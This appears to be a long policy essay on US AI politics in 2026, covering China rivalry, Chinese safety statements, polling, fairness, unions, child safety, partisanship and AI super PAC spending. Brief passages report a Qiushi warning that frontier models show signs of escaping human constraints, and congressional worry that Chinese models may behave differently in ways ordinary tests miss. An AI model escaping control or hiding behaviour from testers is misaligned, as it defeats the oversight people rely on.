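The case that a lead over China in AI matters is strongest in cyberwarfare, where a better model can find weaknesses in an enemy's software before the enemy fixes them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The economic case is weaker. Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gained more from spreading technologies such as electricity through the whole economy than from inventing them first. If he is right, a safety rule that made hospitals more willing to use AI could strengthen a country, while one that slowed their use of AI with paperwork would weaken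 it.

How close China is depends on whether we compare AI models or chips. Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, came fourth among 189 models in one independent comparison, according to *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (周, 2026), a Chinese essay on technological change and global governance. But Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making its own chips.

Two House committees concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on abilities extracted from American models. A developer can extract abilities by training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. This may bring Chinese developers close to the leader, but they can't get ahead by copying alone. If the committees are right, slowing frontier development in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese developers would have less to copy.

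The third premise holds for only some rules. A long pause would slow American developers, and delays in licensing might too. A law on children's chatbots or hiring software would hardly affect frontier research. Someone who opposes all AI regulation because of China is therefore relying on an argument that applies to only some of it.

The last two premises interact. Suppose each country can slow down or race, and we score the result for the United States:

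| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The US slows down** | 3 | 0 |
| **The US races** | x | 1 |

If the US expects to control the AI it builds, racing while China waits looks very attractive, and x might be 4. Then the US does better by racing whatever China does. But if racing could end with nobody in control of the AI, x might be only 2. The US would still race if China did, but it would prefer to slow down if it could be sure China was too.

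Fear of AI takeover can therefore make rivalry a reason to seek a treaty, even if the rivals trust each other no more than before. It also makes inspection crucial. In 张's *AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* ("If AI has a 20% chance of destroying humanity, what should we do?", 2026), Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the organisation AI Safety Connect, told a Chinese interviewer that as long as one side refuses limits, other countries have little reason to slow down alone. American opponents of regulation say much the same, but Miailhe concludes that China and the United States need to agree on limits.

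### Whether China would restrain itself

Chinese officials sent mixed signals in 2026. In September, China dismissed American AI leaders' warnings of disaster as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). That same month, it published a new safety framework that lists loss of control among the risks, as Miailhe noted. On November 3, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*.

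On November 16, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance") (青原, 2026). The article warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop unintended goals and even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, an American expert on Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

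The warning's implications for policy are less clear. The *Qiushi* essay asks for red lines and for AI to stay under human control, but it also wants governments to leave industry reasonable room to experiment. It criticises countries that impose export controls in the name of security, and it proposes starting international cooperation with uncontroversial subjects such as disaster relief. It never calls for slower development. jacquesthibs notes that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", which suggests that at least one leading laboratory is pushing towards the kind of AI the essay warns about.

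Three days after the essay appeared, Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. They had agreed in September to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI risks and keep the technology under human control. Trump listed "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI, as an area for cooperation alongside farm products and energy, according to the state news agency Xinhua's account in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026).

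EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, on the same day, Trump told the wider summit the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. The next day he said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must be involved in any major military action, though the Xinhua account doesn't mention this.

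These events refute the crude version of the fourth premise, that China will leave AI unregulated. China has regulated public chatbots since 2023, partly to protect the party's power, and now promises more laws. But the version that matters for a pause may still hold, because neither government has announced a limit on how capable its AI may become, or a way for the other to verify one. Americans who oppose slowing down unilaterally can still reasonably cite China, but it has become harder to claim that negotiating is pointless.

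### Rivalry as a reason for control

People who fear China often want the government to control AI more tightly. The US government restricts sales of the most advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could get around this by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. A federal rule to close that gap took effect on November 19, the day Trump met Xi. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences for many chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

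An administration that campaigns against AI regulation created this licensing system, which reaches companies on several continents. Together, the two policies make much more sense as an effort to stay ahead of China than as an effort to free technology from the state.

The next day, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China published a report on Chinese open-weight models. It compares the models to telephone equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Removing it later cost taxpayers billions of dollars.

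American companies already depend to some extent on Chinese AI models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that these models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimates that replacing one model could take six months, though most of the others would be easier to replace. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer.

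Both committees accept that running a Chinese model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. But they say Chinese models may behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary tests would miss. AI safety researchers worry about hidden behaviour in American models for similar reasons. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the committees' chairs therefore want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models instead.

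A consistent believer in permissionless innovation should be uneasy about restricting Chinese models. They are cheap, companies can adapt them freely, and the committees concede that American developers offer nothing as good at the price. A startup that had to give them up would pay more or build less. Under Thierer's approach, the committees would have to show serious harm first. Someone worried about rivalry with China wants to act before dependence on the models grows, which is precautionary reasoning.

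When Congress gives the government powers to use against China, the government can also use them against American companies, as it did in June with the export order against Anthropic. A libertarian who supports strict export controls because of China may therefore be strengthening the state power that libertarians fear.

### The September 2026 Politico poll

Americans care about growth and rivalry with China, but they also fear AI. Public First, a London company, surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico between September 13 and 15. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Politico added these together to report that 63% saw a real possibility of it. The margin of error was 2.2 points for the whole sample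 and larger for each group of voters.

| | All adults | Harris voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% | 70% | 60% |
| AI is good enough, so pause development to reduce the risks | 48% | 58% | 44% |
| Keep building advanced AI because of its benefits | 31% | 28% | 40% |

*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Harris voters preferred a pause to continued development by about two to one, while Trump voters were almost evenly divided. But the two groups differed by 14 points on the pause and by 10 on the danger, and that four-point gap is too small to show that growth or China divides them more than fear does.

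Of all respondents, 63% saw a moderate or greater risk but only 48% chose a pause, so at least 15% saw that risk and didn't choose a pause. Some of them may have thought the benefits were worth it. Others may have found that neither answer suited them, because they wanted safety tests without a pause or thought AI was not yet good enough. There was also a lot of alarming news in the week before the poll, including a resignation at Anthropic and Amodei's call for a slowdown.

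The answers about pausing are weak evidence of attitudes toward China, because the argument for continuing mentioned only AI's benefits. Politico asked about rivalry separately. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's finding that respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind, and that Trump's voters in particular prioritized keeping a lead over other countries.

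A Fox News poll nine months earlier was much more lopsided. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 registered voters preferred a careful approach, while 2 in 10 preferred to move fast to stay ahead of countries like China. The polls are too different for an exact comparison, but the wording probably explains part of the gap. Fox offered voters caution without stating its possible downsides, whereas Politico asked whether they would accept falling behind.

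## Concern for fairness, work, children and human dignity

Some people would want the same AI laws no matter which country led in AI or who ended up in power, because they judge AI by how it affects people now. A civil rights lawyer, a Catholic bishop and a truck drivers' union may all back the same bill for this reason. But they disagree about what counts as harm, and some object to one another's remedies.

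### Unfair decisions

The AI Ethics camp worries most about software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, medical care or bail. Such software usually learns from past records, so it can repeat past discrimination even if those records don't include race or sex. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues described how American hospitals used software to choose patients for extra care, with each patient's predicted costs as a stand-in for how sick they were. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the software underestimated how sick the Black patients were. Obermeyer's team calculated that correcting this would raise the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

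A patient the software passed over would probably never find out, so couldn't object. This camp therefore wants the law to require testing for unequal results, an explanation for the person affected, and an appeal to someone who can change the decision.

Weak versions of these rules achieve little. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to publish independent bias audits of their hiring software. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers, they found only 18 audits. The law gave employers a lot of discretion to decide whether it covered their software.

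Testing also requires a definition of fairness, and reasonable definitions conflict. Suppose software predicts which defendants will reoffend if released, and group A reoffends more often than group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Would reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Software flags as dangerous | 50 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 40 | 16 |
| Wrong flags | 10 | 4 |
| Share of harmless defendants wrongly flagged | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

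In both groups, the software catches 80% of future offenders, and 80% of its flags are correct. Yet a harmless person in group A is four times as likely to stay in jail by mistake as one in group B. To remove that difference, a court would have to give up one of the other two equalities, for example by requiring a higher risk score in group A before it calls someone dangerous. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that imperfect predictions always create this conflict when groups reoffend at different rates. A law that bans discrimination without specifying which inequality it prohibits therefore leaves that choice to someone else.

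### Refusing AI altogether

Dan McQuillan thinks that testing the software doesn't address the main problem, because even a fairer algorithm would still sort people into those who deserve help and those who don't. In *Resisting AI* (2022), he argues that AI continues this old bureaucratic habit, and he calls the resulting denial of jobs, loans, medical care and benefits "AI violence". Hannah Arendt called the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann thoughtless, and McQuillan writes of "algorithmic thoughtlessness", because software has no intentions and nobody can hold it to account. He thinks authoritarian governments may well end up using AI, though he doesn't say that all AI is fascist.

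McQuillan also distrusts ethical regulation and public consultations, which he thinks can look democratic while the important decisions happen elsewhere. He wants councils of workers and ordinary people to decide which technology to build and which to refuse, and has called himself an "AI abolitionist". Someone who agreed with him might oppose a law on bias audits because it would make the software respectable.

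A Dutch scandal supports part of his case. The tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and its software treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. But officials also had a harsh policy of demanding full repayment for small errors, which switching off the software would not have ended. In a review, Toni Selkälä called the book "less of a theory and more of a Manifesto".

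### Dignity, family and character

Pope Leo XIV chose his name partly to honour Leo XIII, who defended workers' rights during the industrial revolution. Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) discusses unemployment, the value of work, dependence on technology, new forms of slavery and AI weapons.

In *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*, Leo XIV (2026) argues that people grow through relationships with others who are different from them, and that chatbots imitate such relationships. Because a chatbot is always available and too "affectionate", he writes, a person who relies on it ends up in "a world of mirrors". On this view, a chatbot can harm even someone who enjoys using it. Leo wants regulation to protect people from forming emotional attachments to chatbots, and he doesn't limit this to children. He still describes the task as guiding digital innovation rather than stopping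 it.

Leo also criticises biased data and the control a handful of companies have over AI, concerns he shares with AI Ethics and the populists. He argues from the belief that God made each person in his image. A secular reader can accept much of the argument without that belief, but may find it harder to explain what is wrong when a contented adult prefers a chatbot to friends.

The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, makes claims that are easier to test. In *Protecting the Family in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, its advice to the White House, Toscano and Hayden (2025) argue that men with good jobs are more likely to marry, so automation could break up families or stop them from forming. Their main example is trucking, which employs millions of working-class men and is associated with relatively high marriage rates. They want federal agencies to assess whether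 AI research projects strengthen or erode marriage and parents' authority. They would also give aid and retraining to workers who lose jobs to technology, and keep AI romantic companions off the market.

The link between trucking and marriage doesn't prove that one causes the other, since a reliable man may be more likely both to keep a trucking job and to marry. The evidence also suggests that retraining truckers may not protect their families. Toscano and Hayden cite research that finds lower marriage rates among working-class men in health care, retail and food service. If former truckers mostly moved into those jobs, their families would still suffer by the institute's own reasoning.

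Other conservatives object to the idea that people are becoming obsolete. Compact's *Conservatives Must Resist AI Accelerationism* quotes the AI pioneer Rich Sutton, who said in 2023 that we should embrace "succession" by AI, and responds with the conservative writer Russell Kirk's warning against worshipping progress. Compact's *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here* argues that machines with humanlike conversation would damage morals and culture even if they were guaranteed to be safe. Solving every problem that worries the AI Safety camp would therefore not resolve this objection.

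These conservatives disagree with their own president about AI. In an American Conservative essay, *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*, Nicastro (2026) describes a "Pro-Human Assembly" that Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders headlined in Washington in September. That same week, Trump called AI risk a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

### Unions divided by the work they do

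Unions judge AI by its effect on their members' jobs, pay and control over their work. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, calls for workers to have a say from the research stage onwards and for enforcement that deters employers from breaking the rules, in its statement of principles, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The federation is also asking state legislatures to stop AI from surveilling workers or making health care decisions without human oversight, according to Bomey's *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (2026).

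The federation can't easily ask for a halt to data centres, because some of its largest members build them. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, reports that data centres accounted for all the growth in nonresidential construction spending in July 2026. Excluding them, private nonresidential spending in June was down nearly 8% from a year earlier. Bomey notes that electricians' and plumbers' unions have formed a partnership with OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone to fight construction moratoriums.

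Other unions want the construction to stop. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* reports that about half a dozen union leaders stood with Sanders in April when he called for a moratorium. In August an official of an electricians' local defended data centres in the *New York Times*. The president of a union of office workers replied in the *Guardian* that labour should unite against them because of the technology they make possible. Each took the side you would expect given their members' jobs. The federation's president, Liz Shuler, agrees with the building trades on the moratorium. According to The Real News Network, she told Punchbowl News in June that AI needs guardrails but that a moratorium isn't the way to get them. The federation still hasn't united its members behind a single position on AI, according to Gage.

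The American Federation of Teachers' position is harder to classify. Gage lists the union among the funders of Guardrails Alliance, but Mills Rodrigo reports that the union has also partnered with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers in AI. The union's president appeared at the launch of Sanders's moratorium bill but doesn't support a national moratorium. Actors' and writers' unions are in a separate dispute over consent and payment when companies train AI on their members' work.

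The Teamsters, who represent many drivers, want a human "safety operator" in every robotaxi and autonomous truck. The head of Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, told Axios that trucking is a very dangerous job and that the union's effort is misguided. Crash records could resolve the disagreement about safety, but they probably wouldn't end the dispute, because the union also objects to replacing drivers. A Teamsters vice president complained to Bomey that the technology's whole purpose is "to get rid of the driver".

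Unions have found some allies outside the labour movement. In the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), labour and other groups warn in a letter to Congress that employers' AI could threaten workers' rights and expose workers to discrimination. The Future of Life Institute added its name after the others had sent the letter. Its own 2023 letter had angered critics who thought it ignored present harms.

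### Different harms, some shared remedies

| | What counts as harm | Favoured remedies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Ethics | Unequal decisions that people can't understand or contest | Testing, explanation, appeal |
| McQuillan | Institutions using AI to sort people at all | Refusal, and councils that choose the technology |
| Religious and social conservatives | Damage to family, character or dignity, even if the user is happy | Limits on companions, age checks, aid for displaced workers |
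| Unions | Lost jobs, lower pay, surveillance, less say over work | Bargaining, human oversight, limits on automation |

These concerns lead people to object to different products. Leo would object to a companion chatbot even if it charmed everyone equally and so passed a bias audit. The AI Ethics camp would be troubled by hiring software that rejected qualified women, whether or not it affected anyone's marriage. An electrician may lose nothing from either product.

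Most of these groups can agree on protecting children. Many of them cite the case of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who took his own life in 2024. *Model Legislation* (2025), from the conservative Ethics and Public Policy Center, recounts that he had spent months in an intimate relationship with an AI companion. His mother sued Google and the companion's developer, Character.AI. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026.

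Liability appeals widely because people can support it without agreeing on how AI affects society. They need only think that a company should pay when its product injures someone. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey for the Institute for Family Studies in which about 80% of respondents wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harm to children. Toscano and Stone also found that an app store had rated an AI companion featuring a cartoon girl in a bikini as suitable for ages four and up.

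But a lawsuit needs an identifiable victim and a provable cause, and many of the harms in the table have neither. A rejected applicant may not know that software was involved. A lonely man can't easily sue over friendships he never formed, and replacing a driver with software is usually legal. So each group also wants its own laws, which are harder to agree on.

### Checking everyone's age

Many child-safety campaigners want companies to verify users' ages. The EPPC's *The SAFE CHAT Act Summary* (2025) proposes a state law that would keep children away from AI companions altogether. Parents currently have to find and block every way a child could reach one, which the EPPC calls nearly impossible. The law would make companies responsible for blocking access instead.

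To exclude children, a company has to check adults' ages too. It may ask for a government document or a scan of the user's face, and someone then has to keep that information secure. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said hackers might have obtained photos of identity documents that about 70,000 users had supplied for age-related appeals. People may also be reluctant to ask a chatbot about an illness or a violent husband if they have to identify themselves first.

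According to Gage, the child-safety coalition agrees that companies should be accountable but is divided over whether the law should require them to establish users' ages. Fairplay, Encode and Design It For Us support such a requirement. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and Fight for the Future see it as an identity checkpoint on the internet. CDT signed a letter against age verification with Americans for Prosperity, a group that usually campaigns for lower taxes and less regulation.

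Conservatives have a precedent in the Supreme Court's June 2025 decision to uphold a Texas law that makes pornography sites verify users' ages. But the court relied on the state's power to keep sexual material from children, and much of what an AI companion says isn't sexual. A law that covers all companion conversations may therefore be harder to defend than one limited to sexual ones.

ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from a think tank that technology companies help to fund, suggests a compromise. Operating systems would let parents mark an account as a child's, and adults wouldn't have to prove anything. This would protect privacy much better, but parents would have to turn it on. The centre's proposal would also protect children whose parents do nothing, who may need help most.

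### The charge of moral panic

ITIF also tells legislators not to spread an "addiction" narrative about chatbots. People have panicked about children's entertainment before. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, the Senate held hearings, and publishers adopted a strict code to censor themselves. Carol Tilley, who later studied Wertham's files, found that he had manipulated his evidence.

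Brookings' *From bans to recalls* argues that the proposed bans are really product recalls. Legislators would take unsafe companion chatbots off the market for children until manufacturers showed they had made them safe. The comparison is useful because a ban could be temporary and could exclude ordinary chatbots. But a recall normally follows evidence of a defect in a particular product, whereas these bills would cover a whole category and, like the precautionary principle, make companies prove safety first.

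The evidence of harm is mixed. In 2025 Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues published an experiment in which 981 adults used a chatbot for four weeks. Those who used it more each day tended to end up lonelier and to spend less time with other people. But the participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use, and none of them were children. Deaths like Setzer's are a good reason to require safeguards in conversations about suicide, even though they don't show how AI companions affect most teenagers. The case for banning all companions for minors depends more on how much risk a person will accept while researchers study those effects.

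### "Woke AI"

Another objection is that fairness rules let officials or activists control what AI says. In February 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms, apparently because Google had tuned it to show diverse groups of people. Google apologised and temporarily stopped it from generating pictures of people. In July 2025 Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that told agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. In another order that December, he complained that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination might force AI to produce false results.

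The complaint has some merit. In the example of the two groups of defendants, a rule that equalised wrongful flags could make a court treat people with the same risk score differently because of their group. Many conservatives regard this as discrimination. AI Ethics supporters are mistaken if they say that fairness never conflicts with accuracy.

But making a system fairer often makes it more accurate too. The hospital software predicted costs fairly well but was bad at finding the sickest patients, which was what the hospitals wanted it to do. Correcting its bias would have made it better at that. The Colorado law, as legislators passed it in 2024, was aimed mainly at decisions about things like jobs, loans and housing. Someone could support such a law and still want the government to stay out of how a chatbot describes history.

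Critics of "woke AI" share a premise with Leo XIV, who warns that AI models take on the worldview of the people who build them and can impose it on others. If that is true, a government test of neutrality has the same problem, because the officials who apply it have a worldview too. Trump's July order covers only the models that agencies buy, and any customer may set requirements for what it buys. Still, a developer that wants federal contracts has a reason to adjust the model it sells to everyone else.

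Social conservatives who make this complaint also have to defend their own proposals against it. Toscano and Hayden would stop companies from selling romantic chatbots, even to adults, which would restrict what AI says far more directly than an audit of hiring software. They can argue that such a chatbot is a harmful product rather than an opinion, and supporters of anti-discrimination rules say much the same about software that rejects job applicants.

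## Party loyalty, money and professional interest

A voter with no opinion about hiring software, China or human extinction may still oppose an AI law just because Trump dislikes it and the voter trusts Trump. Other people take a position because of their salary, the shares they own or their dislike of the people on the other side. They often find arguments for that position afterwards, and many sincerely believe that the arguments came first.

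### Following the party

Taking cues from a party is often sensible. Hardly anyone has time to read a bill on auditing frontier models, and someone who has agreed with a party for twenty years can reasonably guess that they would agree with its position on the bill. But people are bad at noticing when they do this. In 2003 the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen published experiments in which students judged welfare policies. Without party labels, liberal students preferred a generous policy and conservative students a strict one. When Cohen told them where their party stood, they adopted its position whatever the policy contained. They denied that the party had influenced them, though they expected it to influence other people, especially their opponents.

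Politicians seem to have divided along party lines over AI rules more than voters have. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which draws on surveys from 2022 and 2023, found that Republican officials were clearly less supportive than Democrats of AI regulation in general and of specific rules such as bias audits for hiring. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst found no similar divide among the public in 2025, according to Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, though they had expected one because the parties usually disagree about regulating business. In their poll, 58% of Americans wanted strict regulation. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026) reports that 72% of likely voters in each party wanted mandatory safety tests before release.

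Politicians' opinions have divided along party lines before the public's, roughly as Converse would have predicted. The public's agreement may also be shallower than it looks, since people give up nothing by telling a pollster that they favour safety tests. When Politico gave voters one argument for a pause and one for continuing, Harris and Trump voters differed by 14 points.

### Trust changes with the president

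In June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, as Anderson and Bishop (2025) report in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. The share of Democrats had risen from 31% in 2021, while the share of Republicans had fallen by nine points since 2023. Yet in a separate survey that March, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. A larger share of Democrats, 54%, trusted the European Union to do so.

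Pew Research Center asked a similar question under President Biden and again under President Trump. The table uses figures from its *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026).

| Little or no confidence in | 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI effectively: Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| The government to regulate AI effectively: Democrats | 54% | 74% |
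| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly: Republicans | 60% | 53% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly: Democrats | 59% | 65% |

Republicans went from being 16 points more sceptical of the government than Democrats to being 13 points less sceptical. A settled view of state power wouldn't produce that reversal, but it isn't necessarily blind loyalty. A Democrat who expects Trump's appointees to write weak rules has a good reason to lose confidence, and may still want strict AI laws. Trust in the regulator is therefore a poor measure of support for regulation.

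The change in opinion about companies is a little harder to explain this way, since the government doesn't run them. The Washington Times (2026) cites an Axios Harris poll in which the two parties viewed AI companies about equally in 2024, but by 2026 Democrats had almost no favourable view of them. Democrats may have been following their party's leaders, or may have noticed the companies' leaders moving closer to Trump.

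*Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024) describes a survey that has asked 11 Americans a day since April 2024 whether they support further development of AI. Republicans' average support overtook Democrats' in December 2024 and stayed ahead in results updated to May 2026. Trump had won the election but hadn't taken office, so his policies can't have caused the initial change. Jones suggests that people may like powerful technologies more when their own party is in power. The exact month of the change is uncertain because the survey has about 330 respondents a month, all from an online panel.

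### Testing for partisan influence

Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians who would win and lose from AI, then sorted them into four groups by their pattern of answers (Dolan, 2026, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*). People who expected AI to harm consumers and replace workers preferred policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt. According to the abstract of *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, these beliefs already matched party divisions, and politicians could easily exploit them.

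The study measured opinions at one moment and didn't try to change them, so it can't show whether people learned their beliefs about AI from their party or chose policies because of what they expected to happen to jobs. In the second case, taking cues from their party had little to do with their choice.

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tried to change people's opinions. In late 2024 they randomly assigned 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to read either an invented politician's statement about AI and automation or no statement. One statement promised new jobs and support for the technology, another warned of lost jobs and promised to protect workers, and a third combined the two.

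Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points, the balanced one raised it by 4.0, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. People who began with a favourable view of the technology reacted more to the pessimistic statement, and those with an unfavourable view reacted more to the optimistic one. So political argument brought the two sides slightly closer together, whereas Borwein's team fears it will push them further apart.

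The invented politicians had no party, however. To measure whether people follow their party on AI, researchers would have to describe the same AI bill to everyone and randomly vary which party supports it. Nobody seems to have published that experiment. Ma and Miles (2025) ran two similar experiments on a hypothetical trade agreement and found that support fell significantly when a person's own party opposed the deal or the other party backed it. I would be surprised if party positions didn't also affect support for AI bills, though voters who already have strong feelings about a nearby data centre may be harder to sway.

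### Jobs and careers

An interest can shape someone's opinion without making them dishonest. An employee with shares in an AI company often hears what a new rule would cost the company and rarely meets anyone it would protect. Supporters of regulation have interests too. Auditors would gain clients from compulsory audits, lawyers would gain cases from liability rules, and many safety researchers and campaigners depend on donors who are worried about AI. They can benefit from a rule, like Yandle's bootleggers, and still sincerely believe in it, like his Baptists.

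But people also choose jobs that suit their beliefs. Someone who fears AI takeover is more likely to look for work in AI safety, so a correlation between people's jobs and their opinions doesn't show that the job came first. Looking at what people thought before they took the job can help. Dean Ball, for example, was criticising California's SB 1047 in 2024, well before he worked for OpenAI.

A politician's main professional interest is keeping the job, and the cryptocurrency industry used this to gain influence. Its super PAC, Fairshake, spent heavily against a few opponents in 2024 to make others afraid of being targeted next. (A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates.) A legislator who drops an AI bill for fear of such a campaign still holds the same beliefs about AI.

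### What the AI groups spent

Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, copied Fairshake's model and shares a strategist with it. It supports light regulation and federal preemption of state AI laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors.

Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million and that Anthropic has given millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money doesn't go to elections. Molly White, an independent researcher who tracks this spending, said the antagonism "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic" (WYSU, 2026).

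Published totals for Leading the Future differ widely. The group said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but that figure included affiliated nonprofits, according to NOTUS (2026). The Federal Election Commission lists $50.3 million for the group's main super PAC that year. Including affiliated super PACs brings the total to only $50.8 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). A filing by Leading the Future (2026) shows another $25 million between January and March. Citation Needed's tracker, *Leading the Future*, lists $80.8 million in receipts for the network and $37.6 million in spending for and against candidates.

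The larger figure helps both sides. It makes Leading the Future look frightening to legislators, and Guardrails Alliance (2026) uses it to warn voters about Silicon Valley billionaires. Outsiders can't check the figure because the affiliated nonprofit doesn't have to name its donors. The FEC records also have gaps. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites The Intercept's finding that the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog says broke disclosure rules.

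*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. More than a quarter of that went into the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and groups that wanted stronger rules spent more to support him. Going by Sledge's figures, Public First spent about $13 million, while Fortune (2026) counts $19 million from all the pro-safety groups.

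Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech, Lasher promised not to take his cues from either company. Unlike Bores, he supports a moratorium on data centres. In an article reposted by Encode, Ball says it wouldn't be crazy to argue that Leading the Future should have backed Bores.

After that the big networks became cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Supporting candidates in safe seats produces high win rates. CNBC reported during the primaries that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won. Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92% for the whole election, but White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites and only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

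### Why the results say little about AI

Smaller groups also joined in, including Guardrails Alliance, the conservative Alliance for a Better Future, and You Can Push Back, which focuses on AI regulation and gets its money from the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen. The table lists some of the main races, mostly from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

| Race | Spending by AI groups | Winner |
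|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1–5.2 million (counts differ) for Darline Graham, Republican | Annie Andrews, Democrat |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins, Republican | Troy Jackson, Democrat |
| Alabama District 2 | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques, Republican, in the primary | Shomari Figures, Democrat |
| Colorado District 8 | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans, Republican. You Can Push Back: $977,000 for Manny Rutinel, Democrat, in the primary | Manny Rutinel, Democrat |
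| North Carolina District 1 | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, Republican, in the primary. Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Don Davis, Democrat |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts, Republican, in the primary | Pete Ricketts, Republican |

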